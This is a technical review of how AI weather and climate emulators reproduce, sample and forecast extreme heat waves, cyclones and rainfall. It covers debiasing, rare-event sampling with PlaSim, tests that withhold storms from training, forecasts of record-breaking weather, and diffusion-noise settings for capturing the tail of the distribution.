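Training to minimise error also causes smoothing, because blurred forecasts have smaller errors on average when the outcome is uncertain. In *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability*, Decancq, Mortier and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in six emulators of real weather, 10 to 15 days ahead. FuXi had the smallest average temperature error worldwide, but it was 25–75% less variable than ERA5 over most of the globe. It uses a separate network for days 10 to 15, and its maps lose detail abruptly between day 10 and day 11. The later network was trained on less predictable cases, which suggests that the training objective caused the loss of detail. For most lead times, FuXi forecast less than 10% of the extreme heat that occurred. AIFS, ECMWF's emulator, kept more detail and produced about 65% of the observed area of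 extreme heat.

Uncertainty probably matters less for the PlaSim emulators. The Pangu-based design learns to predict only six hours ahead, when the outcome is nearly certain, so blurring its predictions would do little to reduce its training error. Spectral bias is therefore the more plausible explanation, although small losses of detail at each step could also build up over a long run.

Both emulators also had seasonal biases, which the slides tentatively link to soil moisture. PlaSim simulates soil moisture, but the emulators leave it out. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (2026) finds a related weakness in other emulators.

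### Correcting the mean and the spread

The researchers then corrected the emulated values after the simulation, a step known as debiasing. They adjusted the mean and the standard deviation, which in its usual form means replacing each emulated value x with

m_P + (s_P / s_E)(x − m_E)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation, and P and E stand for PlaSim and the emulator. Wikner and colleagues report that this made the emulators more accurate than extreme value analysis. They map this comparison globally for heat waves with a return period of 2,000 years.

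The likely reason is that extreme value analysis has to estimate the shape of the tail from the few largest values in a short record. The corrected emulator instead takes the shape from its own simulated weather and needs the record only for a mean and a standard deviation, which ordinary years help to determine. The correction can't fix errors in the shape, so it works only if the emulator has the shape right.

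Even these two numbers are uncertain. With one value per summer, 100 years of data give the standard deviation to within about 7%. In the normal example, an error of that size could shift the estimate of a true 1,000-year return period to as little as about 500 years or as much as about 2,200. ERA5 covers even fewer years, and the climate changes over its record.

Debiasing is also more useful for estimating a risk than for making training data, because it corrects the statistics of only one quantity. A downstream model learns from whole weather maps, and stretching the temperatures while leaving pressure, wind and humidity alone would create combinations that neither PlaSim nor the emulator produced. Wikner calls the biases "difficult to correct with conventional training methodologies", which is consistent with the success of debiasing because rescaling an emulator's output is much easier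 than training an emulator that doesn't need rescaling.

### A harsher verdict on the raw emulator

Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, tested a Pangu-based emulator trained on 100 years of PlaSim output. They ran PlaSim 50,000 times through the same summer, beginning on 2 July from very slightly different starting states, and recorded the average temperature over France in the first week of August. They did the same for the US Midwest. Then they ran the emulator 50,000 times from the same starting states.

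The emulator again produced weeks much hotter than any in its training data, but its return periods were wrong even for events expected once a decade. Both its mean and its variability were inaccurate. For France, its estimate was correct at a return period of about 2,000 years, but the researchers say this was because two curves happened to cross, as in the last row of the table above.

Both experiments show that emulators can generate heat waves beyond their training record and that the uncorrected return periods can't be trusted. Their conclusions about the emulator's usefulness differ, mainly because Lancelin and colleagues did not debias its output. A correction fitted to 100 PlaSim years might have improved their result considerably, but they don't report one.

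The tests also measure different things. The slides describe the emulators' general climate as correct, with biases of a few per cent in the mean, but errors could still be larger in one region in one week of August. The 50,000 runs also all repeat a single summer, which for France was the one with the hottest first week of August in the training data. A "1,000-year" heat wave here is one that occurs in one out of 1,000 runs started from that summer's early July conditions. Lancelin and colleagues note that starting the runs in spring would remove this dependence on early July.

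### Using the emulator to choose physical simulations

Lancelin and colleagues had a different job in mind for the emulator. In their method, called AI+RES, all the heat waves come from PlaSim, and the emulator only helps to decide which PlaSim runs to continue. RES stands for rare-event sampling, a family of techniques that spend computing time on the simulations most likely to produce the event of interest. The procedure has five steps:

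1. Start 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July and let them drift apart for 20 days.
2. On 22 July, make 100 emulator forecasts from the current state of each run to the end of the target week. The average forecast temperature is the run's score.
3. Duplicate runs with high scores and stop runs with low ones, keeping the total at 400. Disturb the surface pressure slightly so that the copies diverge.
4. Continue in PlaSim for five days, then repeat the scoring and selection on 27 July and 1 August.
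5. Let PlaSim simulate the target week, and weight each run to undo the effect of the selection.

The weights make the result a probability. If the algorithm makes four copies of a run, each copy counts for a quarter of the original. In general, the estimated chance that the temperature A exceeds a level a is

P(A > a) ≈ (W/N) Σ e^(−Vᵢ)

The sum covers only the runs that exceeded a. N is 400, W is a normalising factor that the algorithm accumulates as it runs, and Vᵢ is the run's score at the last selection, in standard deviations from the average run, multiplied by the constant for that selection, which is 2. A run that scored two standard deviations above average has V = 4 and counts about 1/55 as much as an average run. This weighting exactly offsets the selection in the run's favour.

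Errors in the emulator do not bias the estimate, because the weights depend only on the selection, which the algorithm records exactly. If every forecast were 3 °C too cold, the selection would not change, since the algorithm subtracts the average score. If the emulator ranked the runs badly, the estimate would still be right on average over many repetitions, but any single estimate could be far off.

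The standard form of rare-event sampling uses the current temperature as the score, which works for hot seasons but is a poor guide to a hot week ten days away. In the same test, its return-period curve flattened beyond about 100 years, falsely suggesting an upper limit on heat waves. The method is unbiased in theory, but it kept stopping the runs that would have become the hottest. In one AI+RES experiment, by contrast, the algorithm made many copies of a run that was cool on 27 July and then heated up rapidly.

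With 400 runs, AI+RES matched the reference up to a return period of 50,000 years. An ordinary set of 400 runs was accurate only up to a return period of about 50 years. Extreme value analysis of 400 values gave a range that included the right answer, but around 10,000 years that range was up to four times as wide as the one from AI+RES. The reference itself has only 50,000 runs, of which about five should exceed the 10,000-year level and one the 50,000-year level, so confidence in the rarest estimates rests more on the mathematics of the weights than on the match with the reference.

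The computational saving was roughly 100-fold at a return period of 10,000 years, except in France. There, the reduction in uncertainty was equivalent to a 25-fold saving at about 2,500 years and only a 10-fold saving for the rarest events. Lancelin and colleagues attribute this decline to sampling error. They suspect that the results were worse for France than for the Midwest because soil moisture, which the emulator lacks, matters more in France.

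These factors leave out the computing time for the emulator's forecasts, which was substantial in this test. Three rounds of 40,000 forecasts come to about 100 emulated days for every PlaSim day, and the emulator was only about ten times as fast as PlaSim on the hardware used. By that count, the forecasts took around ten times as long as the simulations they guided. With a computationally demanding physical model and an emulator 10,000 times as fast, the forecasts would add only about 1% to the simulation time.

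### Extremes for training and validation

AI+RES can help address the shortage of extremes in training data. The emulator influences which heat waves are included, but PlaSim computes every temperature, wind and pressure, so the emulator introduces no errors into these values. With a 100-fold reduction in computation, 400 runs yield about four 1-in-10,000-year heat waves, compared with an average of 0.04 from 400 ordinary runs. For French heat waves rarer than 1 in 100 years, the average weather maps from AI+RES closely matched those from all 50,000 runs. Maps from 400 ordinary runs, which should contain about four such events, showed a spurious feature north of Scandinavia.

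Lancelin and colleagues propose using such collections to train and validate emulators, and Wikner and colleagues list this as a next step. According to the University of Chicago, Wikner expects the better emulators to speed up the sampling in turn.

Anyone training on such a collection would need to keep the weights, or the downstream model would learn that 10,000-year heat waves are common. The events are also less varied than one might expect from their number, because copies made on 22 July share the same first 20 days. The researchers assessed diversity by measuring how far back the runs shared an ancestor. It stayed fairly high up to a return period of about 1,000 years, then fell quickly for the Midwest but not for France.

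Validation is also harder if the events were selected with the same emulator that is being tested. Heat waves that the emulator fails to predict, perhaps because they depend on dry soil, will be rare in the collection and carry large weights. The weights correct for this on average, but the estimate is noisiest where the emulator is weakest. Selecting the test events with a different emulator would make the check less circular.

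### Sampling error and model error

The error in a probability estimated from an emulator's output has three parts:

estimate − truth = (estimate − emulator) + (emulator − parent) + (parent − truth)

Each word stands for a probability of the same event. The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows or the sampling method improves. The other two are model error. The middle bracket is the error the emulator adds, and the last is the error it inherits from its parent. Generating more emulated years changes neither. In AI+RES the middle bracket disappears because the estimate comes from the parent.

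Several groups have applied rare-event sampling to the emulator instead. In *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion emulator of the climate model MPI-ESM. They guide 1,024 samples at once towards a chosen extreme as the network removes the noise, duplicating promising samples and dropping others. They use weights to recover the extreme's probability. The logic resembles that of AI+RES, but the emulator produces the extremes.

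The main test concerns hot, dry Julys in the Pacific Northwest in a world 1.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation. For events with probabilities of about 1 in 300, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 70,000, the estimates were within 4% of a reference built from about ten million ordinary samples from the same emulator. The method was 9, 47 and 1,413 times as efficient as ordinary sampling at those three probabilities. Because the reference came from the same emulator, the test is a sound check of the sampling method but not of whether the emulator's heat waves are realistic.

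In the rarest case, extreme heat and extreme dryness coincide in the emulator about 1,400 times as often as they would if they were independent. Sampling can measure that figure precisely, but only a comparison with MPI-ESM could show whether the emulator learned it correctly. Subedi and colleagues state that their estimates carry "any errors of an approximate score", where the score is what the network learned about the distribution of its training data.

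In a similar study of tropical cyclones, *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator*, Schreck, Chapman and colleagues (2026) split a storm's growth into stages of falling central pressure and multiply the chances of passing each one. Over 98 starting dates in the 2022 Atlantic season, the resulting rates averaged 1.03 times those from direct sampling of the same emulator, with a margin of 0.15. They point out that this check can't detect a fault that biases both estimates the same way. For example, their emulator holds sea temperature fixed during each forecast, and any resulting error would affect both.

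Model error can even vary between saved versions of one network. In *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators*, Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026) found that the cyclones their emulator generated changed from one stage of training to another. They improved the statistics by averaging the network's parameters over training. A perfect sampling method applied to each version would have given precise but conflicting answers. They too specify that their probabilities describe the model's learned distribution, not the true one.

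### PlaSim and the real atmosphere

None of the PlaSim experiments can measure the last bracket, the gap between the parent and the truth. Lancelin and colleagues say their work does not address how faithfully PlaSim's rare events represent the real world. Their version of PlaSim keeps carbon dioxide at 360 parts per million and repeats the same yearly cycle of sea temperature, so it has no global warming, El Niño or marine heat waves. It represents soil moisture as a simple bucket that fills with rain and dries out.

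AI+RES could work with a more realistic model, and the researchers intend to try. That should reduce the inherited error, but running such a model 50,000 times would take too much computation. Without those runs, a false ceiling like the one in the standard method would be much harder to recognise.

PlaSim can depart far from reality. In the emulator's training data, the hottest first week of August in the Midwest averaged 44.3 °C across day and night over a region of nine grid cells, far above anything the real Midwest has experienced. An emulator that reproduced PlaSim's return periods perfectly would also reproduce these unrealistic temperatures.

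## Extreme storms withheld from training

PlaSim can simulate as many extreme heat waves as a test needs, but some are far hotter than any on Earth. Real extremes avoid this problem but are scarce. Researchers can use them to test a model by removing the strongest known events from the training data, training the model on the rest, and checking whether it can forecast or generate the removed events. A 2017 hurricane removed this way is as new to the model as an unprecedented storm would be to a model trained on the whole record. Climate scientists call events physically possible but absent from the data "gray swans".

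### Category 5 cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran this test on FourCastNet, an emulator that learns from ERA5 to predict the weather six hours ahead. They measured a cyclone's strength by the sea-level pressure at its centre, which falls below the normal value of about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa) as the storm intensifies. They counted a storm as Category 5, the highest class, if its pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours.

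The group prepared five versions of the training data for 1979 to 2015:

- the full dataset
- a dataset without any global weather map on which tropical pressure fell below 988 hPa, which removes roughly Categories 3 to 5 and a quarter of the data
- a dataset of the same reduced size that keeps all the strong cyclones and omits other maps at random
- a dataset without strong cyclones in the Western Pacific
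- a dataset without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic

The researchers trained five networks on each version of the dataset and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, using 51 slightly different starting states per storm. The networks trained on strong cyclones forecast the intensification fairly well, although their storms were somewhat too weak. The networks trained without them produced storms whose pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. A few runs reached 970 hPa, but only because they were becoming unstable. Networks trained on the randomly reduced dataset performed as well as those trained on the full one, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the poor forecasts.

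Ordinary scores did not reveal this failure, because all the networks performed about equally well on global weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and cyclone tracks. Checking whether the winds balanced the pressure gradient, as they do in real cyclones, would not have revealed it either. The networks that forecast the strong storms well violated that balance near the centre about as badly as those that failed.

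Sun and colleagues warn that long emulator runs may therefore contain no reliable information about storms stronger than those in the training data. They tested only one emulator and one hazard, and they say models might learn other extremes from weaker examples. The PlaSim emulators produced heat waves far hotter than any in their 100 training years, so the limit evidently doesn't apply to every kind of event.

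### Learning from storms elsewhere

The networks trained without strong cyclones in a single ocean did much better. They forecast the intensification of every tested storm in that ocean, often to well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, they matched the networks trained on the full dataset. They had apparently learned about strong cyclones in one ocean from those in another.

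Such learning seems to require storms that work in the same way. The dataset without strong tropical cyclones still contained many midlatitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help. Midlatitude storms draw their energy mainly from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones depend on the heat released by condensing water vapour.

In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish extrapolation (learning from weaker local events) from translocation (learning from equally strong events in other regions). They use this distinction to explain forecasts of the rain that flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024. In ERA5, a 100 km by 100 km area around the city averaged 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. The highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, the AI model GraphCast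 forecast 55 mm, while FuXi forecast less than 33 mm.

The storm was unprecedented for Dubai, but it was a midlatitude type of cyclone, and the training data contained many of these with as much rain or more elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The researchers found no evidence that GraphCast had extrapolated from weaker local storms. GraphCast did poorly on the five wettest storms of this type from 2020 to 2023, each with more than 90 mm of rain in 12 hours.

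The evidence for translocation here is indirect. Retraining GraphCast without the similar storms would have been the decisive test, but it was too expensive. Instead, the group traced which parts of the input map influenced the rainfall forecast for Dubai and found an influence from much of the globe. This shows that the network can use distant information, but it doesn't show that the network learned from distant storms. FuXi was also trained on ERA5 and still missed the rainfall amount, so having similar storms in the training data is not enough to ensure an accurate forecast.

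This study also used ERA5 as the truth. Weather stations recorded much larger totals. In *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report 144 mm in 24 hours at Dubai Airport and up to 259.5 mm elsewhere in the country. These figures don't conflict with ERA5, because a 24-hour total at one station will normally exceed a 12-hour average over a large area. But GraphCast's success was in forecasting the event as ERA5 represents it.

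A withholding test has to account for translocation, in which a model applies what it learned from storms in one region to another. Removing a region's worst storm while leaving similar ones elsewhere in the training data tests this transfer, not whether the model can extrapolate to storms more extreme than any it was trained on.

### StormGen

Sun and colleagues wrote in their cyclone paper that nobody had yet shown a generative model producing physically realistic extremes beyond its training data. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) tried to show this in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* with StormGen, a generator of hourly rainfall maps for southeast Texas.

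StormGen's training data come from the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a US weather model with a 3 km grid that takes in radar and other observations. The group found 389 storms in HRRR's one-hour forecasts from 2015 to 2024 and trained the generator on 268 of them. The "observed" storms in this study are therefore model output too.

Each generated storm begins with up to six hours of rainfall maps from a real one. The user specifies the generated storm's properties, including its duration, total rainfall and highest rainfall rate. A neural network estimates the rest of the storm, and a diffusion model then adds realistic variation to all the remaining hours at once, which avoids the build-up of errors in step-by-step simulation.

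Before training, the researchers removed all 96 storm windows that fell beyond a boundary marking the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall. These included Hurricane Harvey, which struck Texas in August 2017. They then generated 32 storms for each withheld window, 3,072 in all. The generator received the withheld storm's opening rainfall and a general request for an extreme storm, based on the training data, but not the storm's own duration or peak.

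Many of the generated storms fell beyond the boundary, where the generator had no training examples. For a typical withheld storm, 34.4% of its 32 counterparts came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak. This share varied between storms but did not fall steadily with severity.

StormGen thus did what FourCastNet could not, but its task was probably easier. The boundary removed extreme combinations of duration and peak, so the remaining data could still include long storms with moderate peaks and short storms with very high ones. StormGen may have needed only to combine durations and peaks from its training data. It was also asked for an extreme storm, while FourCastNet had to predict from the weather alone that a cyclone would intensify. Finally, StormGen's training storms came right up to the boundary, whereas FourCastNet had to extrapolate from 988 hPa to below 970 hPa.

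The 34.4% also lacks a baseline. If storms picked at random from beyond the boundary matched one another almost as often, the opening rainfall would have contributed little to that figure.

For Harvey, the researchers gave the generator one hour of rainfall from around landfall and produced 64 continuations. These lasted 32 to 96 hours, compared with 71 hours of available HRRR data, and like Harvey they brought rain in repeated bursts. The amounts were less accurate. Over two watersheds north of central Houston, the median continuation brought 268 mm in the next 24 hours, 60% more than the 168 mm in HRRR, and one in ten brought more than about 460 mm. The result shows only that the real total lay within a very wide range, although the abstract describes it as a successful reconstruction of Harvey's catchment totals.

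StormGen's storms are generally too long and too wet. Tsao and colleagues recommend treating them as scenarios, not as extra years of record, and say their frequency and size need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate return periods.

Two other comparisons in the paper provide no evidence about StormGen. One compares it with a rainfall forecasting model over 24 hours, but the supplement describes the fields and forecasts as "constructed examples". The other tests whether generated storms fill gaps in a short flood record, but it used altered HRRR storms in place of StormGen's output. The introduction and the main text also report different results for that test, with coverage rising from 60% to 76% in one and from 72% to 97% in the other. The withholding test doesn't depend on either comparison, but independent replication would be worthwhile.

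### New storms or copies

A generator can produce realistic storms by copying its training data, but copies add nothing to a short record. To check for copying, Tsao and colleagues measured each generated storm's distance from the nearest training storm and its resemblance to a separate set of real storms. A distance close to zero indicates a copy. The second measure is needed because random noise is far from every training storm but does not resemble real ones.

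The researchers used real storms outside the training set to judge how far generated storms should be from the training data. StormGen's storms were about as far from the training data as those real storms were, and resembled the separate set just as closely. The researchers ran the same check on stochastic storm transposition, which moves real storms to new places within a region. Its storms were either near-duplicates of training storms or no longer resembled real ones.

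Whether a generated storm counts as a copy depends on the distance measure. If the measure compares maps cell by cell, a training storm shifted by 30 km counts as new. If it compares only summary properties such as duration and total rainfall, two quite different storms can count as identical. Copying in the tail, where examples are few and easiest to memorise, can also go unnoticed in a result for the whole catalogue. The withholding test covers that case better, because a generator can't copy a storm, such as Harvey, that was never in its training data.

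The researchers also counted how many of the most severe 2% of reference storms had a close counterpart in each catalogue. StormGen's catalogue contained a counterpart for 45% of these storms, compared with 33% for an equally large catalogue of HRRR storms and 3% for transposition. The uncertainty ranges of the first two overlap, so the researchers say that StormGen matches a real catalogue rather than improving on it.

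Those ranges are probably too narrow, because many of the reference entries behind them presumably come from the same few storms. The top 2% of each 6,000-entry catalogue is about 120 entries, but the top 2% of the 389 storms in the archive is only about eight. Transposition may also have been a weak baseline. Its storms kept only 7% of the real variability at the finest scale. Moving a storm should not remove its detail, which suggests that some processing step had smoothed them.

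### Forecasts of record-breaking weather

Weather records set after a model's training period can test it on unseen extremes without anyone having to withhold data, because each record is more extreme than anything in the training data for that place. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected all the land records for heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020. They counted 162,751 heat records for 2020 by grid cell and calendar month, though one heat wave can set records in many neighbouring cells.

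They compared GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, with ECMWF's high-resolution physical forecast. The AI models did better on ordinary weather in most cases, but the physical forecast was better on all three kinds of record at almost all lead times. The AI models forecast too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the event exceeded the old record. Judging forecasts only on events that happened can favour a model that predicts extremes too often, so the group also selected events by the forecast instead of the outcome, and the physical model still did better.

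In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and likewise concluded that physical models still perform better on record-breaking events. Only a handful of those studies covered such events, and nearly all such evaluations used deterministic AI models, which produce a single forecast instead of an ensemble. The review excluded preprints, including two from October 2026 that tested AI ensembles and found results more favourable to AI.

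*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble for 2022. In forecasts made three days ahead, the AI ensembles' probabilities of record heat had squared errors 21% and 24% lower than the physical ensemble's. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but the corrected probabilities were still less accurate than the AI ensembles'.

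Wessel and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the type of forecast. A deterministic model trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes, whereas ECMWF's high-resolution forecast describes one of them.

Suppose that temperature, measured in standard deviations above its usual value, follows a normal distribution, and that a physical forecast has the same variability as the actual temperature and a correlation of 0.9 with it. Multiplying every forecast by 0.9 then gives the lowest possible squared error without changing the information the forecast contains.

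| | Physical forecast | Scaled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error on all days | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Average forecast when the outcome is 3 | 2.70 | 2.43 |
| Root-mean-square error when the outcome is 3 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Average forecast when the outcome is 4 | 3.60 | 3.24 |
| Root-mean-square error when the outcome is 4 | 0.59 | 0.86 |

The scaled forecast is slightly better overall but clearly worse on extremes, and it underestimates larger events by more. It predicts values above 3 only about a third as often as they occur. Zhang and colleagues found this same pattern, and here it arises without any failure to extrapolate.

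However, this explanation is incomplete, because Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap at short lead times, where the correlation is close to 1 and the two forecasts nearly coincide. Part of the gap may therefore be a real failure to extrapolate, which Wessel and colleagues do not rule out.

The studies also cover different years and treat different data as the truth. In 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and the starting states of ECMWF's forecasts contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When scored against ERA5, the AI ensembles no longer had a clear lead over the physical ensemble and did worse on some measures. Weather station measurements favored the AI ensembles, which reduced the squared error for records by 7–19%, but about half of the station records were hotter than every AI forecast.

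The other October study, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), examined 178 tropical cyclones. For 2025, the best AI ensemble predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms that qualified for the comparison. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately. But its peak winds were too weak, while ECMWF's stayed within 10% of the reference.

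The weak winds seem to come from ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds. The developers trained the model on ERA5 and then fine-tuned it on ECMWF's more detailed operational data, but its storm intensities stayed closer to ERA5's. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance doesn't prove the cause.

Good forecasts of records are encouraging for synthetic data, but forecasting a record is easier than generating one from scratch. A forecast starts from the real atmosphere, in which a heat wave may already be developing, whereas a free-running emulator has to produce those conditions itself and at the right rate. A global model may also have been trained on many days similar to a local record, since a temperature that breaks the July record in Edinburgh would be ordinary in Madrid.

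### Real hurricanes turned into unobserved ones

A press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) lists remedies for the weakness that Zhang and colleagues found, including adding simulated extremes to the training data. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) describes a way to make such extremes from real weather and lists synthetic training data as one use for them.

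Their method searches for a small change in today's weather that would produce a severe storm a few days later. It uses NeuralGCM, which combines a conventional solver for the large-scale flow with a neural network for the processes the solver leaves out. The whole model is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a change in any starting value would affect the later storm. The search adjusts the starting state 1,000 times to reduce

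J = (z − g)² + α × (mean squared change in starting temperatures) + β × (mean squared jump in the first hour)

Here z is the height of the 1,000 hPa pressure surface at a chosen place and time, and g is a very low target for z. The height is low when a deep storm is there. The second term keeps the starting state close to the real one, and the third suppresses noise.

The main example is Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Nova Scotia in September 2022. In the altered version, it turned west towards the US coast and merged with a midlatitude weather system, as Hurricane Sandy had done in 2012. The altered storm's pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. It fell to 940 hPa when α was five times as large, and to 896 hPa with no penalty.

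Hakim and Agrawal describe the model's failure to resolve the hurricane's core as a major weakness and say they cannot estimate its effects. The grid cells are about 300 km across. In the unaltered simulation, Fiona's central pressure was 985–990 hPa for most of the period, while the real storm's was 930–935 hPa. Finer versions of the model, started from the same altered state, still produced a storm deeper than Sandy, with a pressure of 929 hPa at a grid spacing of about 80 km. These runs support the storm's track and merger more than its inner structure, and a downstream model trained on these storms would learn the wrong winds near the centre.

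The method also gives no probabilities. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced anything like the altered storm. The midlatitude system reached −22 °C at a height of about 5.5 km, slightly colder than the −21 °C record for that date and hour at a nearby balloon station. The storm therefore seems possible but very unlikely. Unlike the heat waves that AI+RES selects, these storms have no weights to indicate how often they should appear in a training set.

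The FourCastNet experiment could be extended to test whether synthetic storms are useful for training. Sun and colleagues discuss adding strong synthetic cyclones to the dataset from which they had removed the real ones. If the retrained model then forecast real Category 5 storms, it would have learned something true about them from the synthetic ones. The researchers consider physically based synthetic storms more promising for this than those from generative models, but note that fitting the physically based storms into realistic global weather maps is an unsolved problem.

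### Past the strongest storm on record

A withholding test covers the range between the strongest event left in training and the strongest event on record, but users of synthetic data want to know about events above that range. If a model can't extrapolate from Category 2 to a known Category 5 storm, there is no reason to trust its output for anything stronger. Success is weaker evidence, because applying it to stronger storms requires assuming that whatever the model learned continues to hold. Repeating the test with several boundaries would show whether performance declines as the gap widens. Zhang and colleagues did a version of this when they plotted errors against the record margin, and the errors grew with the margin.

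In *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, Risser, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) trained an emulator on data up to 2016 and ran 7,424 forecasts from each day of the record-hot summer of 2023. Only 0.6% of observed land temperatures fell outside the range of these forecasts, compared with about 6% for ECMWF's 50 forecasts. On that basis, the researchers treat simulated heat waves hotter than the real ones as plausible versions of that summer.

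A larger ensemble naturally covers a wider range, however. If the real weather behaved like one more member, it would fall outside a 50-member range about 4% of the time and outside a 7,424-member range about 0.03% of the time. The larger ensemble missed roughly 20 times as many events as expected, while ECMWF's missed 1.5 times as many. The emulator covers more of the extremes that occurred, and the group reports that its average spread matches its average error, but its outermost members are not a reliable guide to how hot the summer could have become.

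Withholding storms is also a poor way to check how often unprecedented events should occur. An ordinary 40-year record probably lacks a 1-in-1,000-year storm by chance, but its other storms still give some indication of the tail. A record with every strong cyclone removed could hardly arise by chance, and a generator that reproduced it perfectly would make no strong cyclones. For return periods, Sun and colleagues therefore suggest comparing a long emulator run with an equally long physical simulation, as the PlaSim studies did.

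## Kilometre-scale storms and the far tail

PlaSim's grid cells are much too wide to resolve a thunderstorm or the eye of a hurricane. Models that simulate individual storms need cells a few kilometres across and far more computation. One of the longest global simulations of this kind covers 11 years and was run with X-SHiELD, a 3 km model from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory. Each simulated year took more than eight days on 27,648 processor cores.

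Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) have built two emulators of this simulation. Perkins, Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *HiRO-ACE*, emulated its rainfall. Kwa, Perkins and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator*, added wind and pressure and redesigned the training to capture the far tail. According to Ai2's *HiRO-ACEv2*, the new version produces global data with about 1/300 of the computation X-SHiELD needs. One graphics processor could produce a 1,000-year record for a region 16° on a side in less than two weeks.

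The emulator first uses a coarse model, ACE2S, to simulate global weather on a 100 km grid in six-hour steps. A second model, HiRO, then sharpens each map by dividing every coarse cell into 1,024 finer ones, a step called downscaling. HiRO starts from a smooth interpolation of the coarse map and uses a diffusion model to generate a correction that adds the detail. The researchers trained both models on the simulated years 2014 to 2022 and kept 2023 for testing.

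The first version of HiRO matched the parent model's rainfall up to the 99.99th percentile, about 500 mm a day. But its 99.9999th percentile was only 78% of the parent's, even when it used the parent's own coarse maps as input. The shortfall in frequency was probably larger than this 22% shortfall in intensity. In a heavy tail with shape ξ = 0.2, the chance of exceeding a value falls roughly with the fifth power of that value, so an emulator with this shortfall would exceed the parent's 99.9999th percentile only about 30% as often as the parent does.

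Many of the missing extremes were isolated storms over tropical oceans. Averaged over a 100 km cell, such a storm looks like moderate rain of 100–200 mm a day, and tropical cells with moderate rain rarely contain an extreme.

### Noise strong enough to hide a storm

A diffusion model learns by removing noise from training examples. The developers rescale each variable to a standard deviation of 1 and add noise of strength σ in the same units. HiRO's training minimises the average of

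λ(σ) × w × [D(y + n; σ, x) − y]²

Here y is the true correction, n is the noise, x is the coarse map and D is the network's estimate of y. The weights w and λ set how much each variable and each noise level counts.

The usual noise settings come from image generation, where pixel values stay within fixed limits. The heaviest rain in X-SHiELD is far more than ten standard deviations above the average. If the training noise is too weak to hide such a storm, the network learns only to restore storms that are still partly visible. Generation starts from pure noise, which contains no trace of a storm, so the network tends to leave the storm out. *Downscaling weather forecasts from Low- to High-Resolution with Diffusion Models* (Dumont Le Brazidec, Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related fault, in which the network treats a chance pattern in the noise as real weather and refines it.

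The noise has to be much stronger than the storm's own values, because a storm covers many cells and averaging over them cancels noise. Suppose that a storm adds 30 standard deviations of rain to each of 400 cells, an area about 65 km square. An ideal detector that knew the storm's place and shape could tell a noisy map with the storm from one without it with probability

Φ(30 × √400 / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At σ = 200 the detector is right 93% of the time. At σ = 2,000 it is right 56% of the time, little better than guessing.

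The table shows how often three training schemes use strong noise. In the first two, the logarithm of σ follows a normal distribution with mean −1.2. In the third, every tenfold range of σ is equally likely.

| Training noise | Share with σ above 10 | Share with σ above 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Image default (spread 1.2) | 0.2% | 0.000003% |
| HiRO version 1 (spread 1.8) | 2.6% | 0.015% |
| Log-uniform, 0.005 to 2,000 | 41% | 18% |

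The first version of HiRO started generation at σ = 200, a noise level that was rare in its training. For the second version, Kwa and colleagues raised the starting noise to σ = 2,000. They plotted the training error against σ and chose a value safely beyond the point where the curve levelled off. This levelling off indicates that the noise hides even the largest values.

### What the changes did to the tail

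Kwa and colleagues took log-uniform noise from *Climate in a Bottle* (2025), which describes another two-stage emulator. This noise improved extreme rainfall but had no significant effect on extreme wind or pressure, which vary over a much narrower range. Dumont Le Brazidec and colleagues, at ECMWF, similarly trained for a million steps with the image settings to learn fine detail, then for 100,000 steps with noise up to σ = 10,000 to learn extremes. *Precipitation Downscaling Using Foundation Model-Conditioned Diffusion* (2026) also uses log-uniform noise for rainfall.

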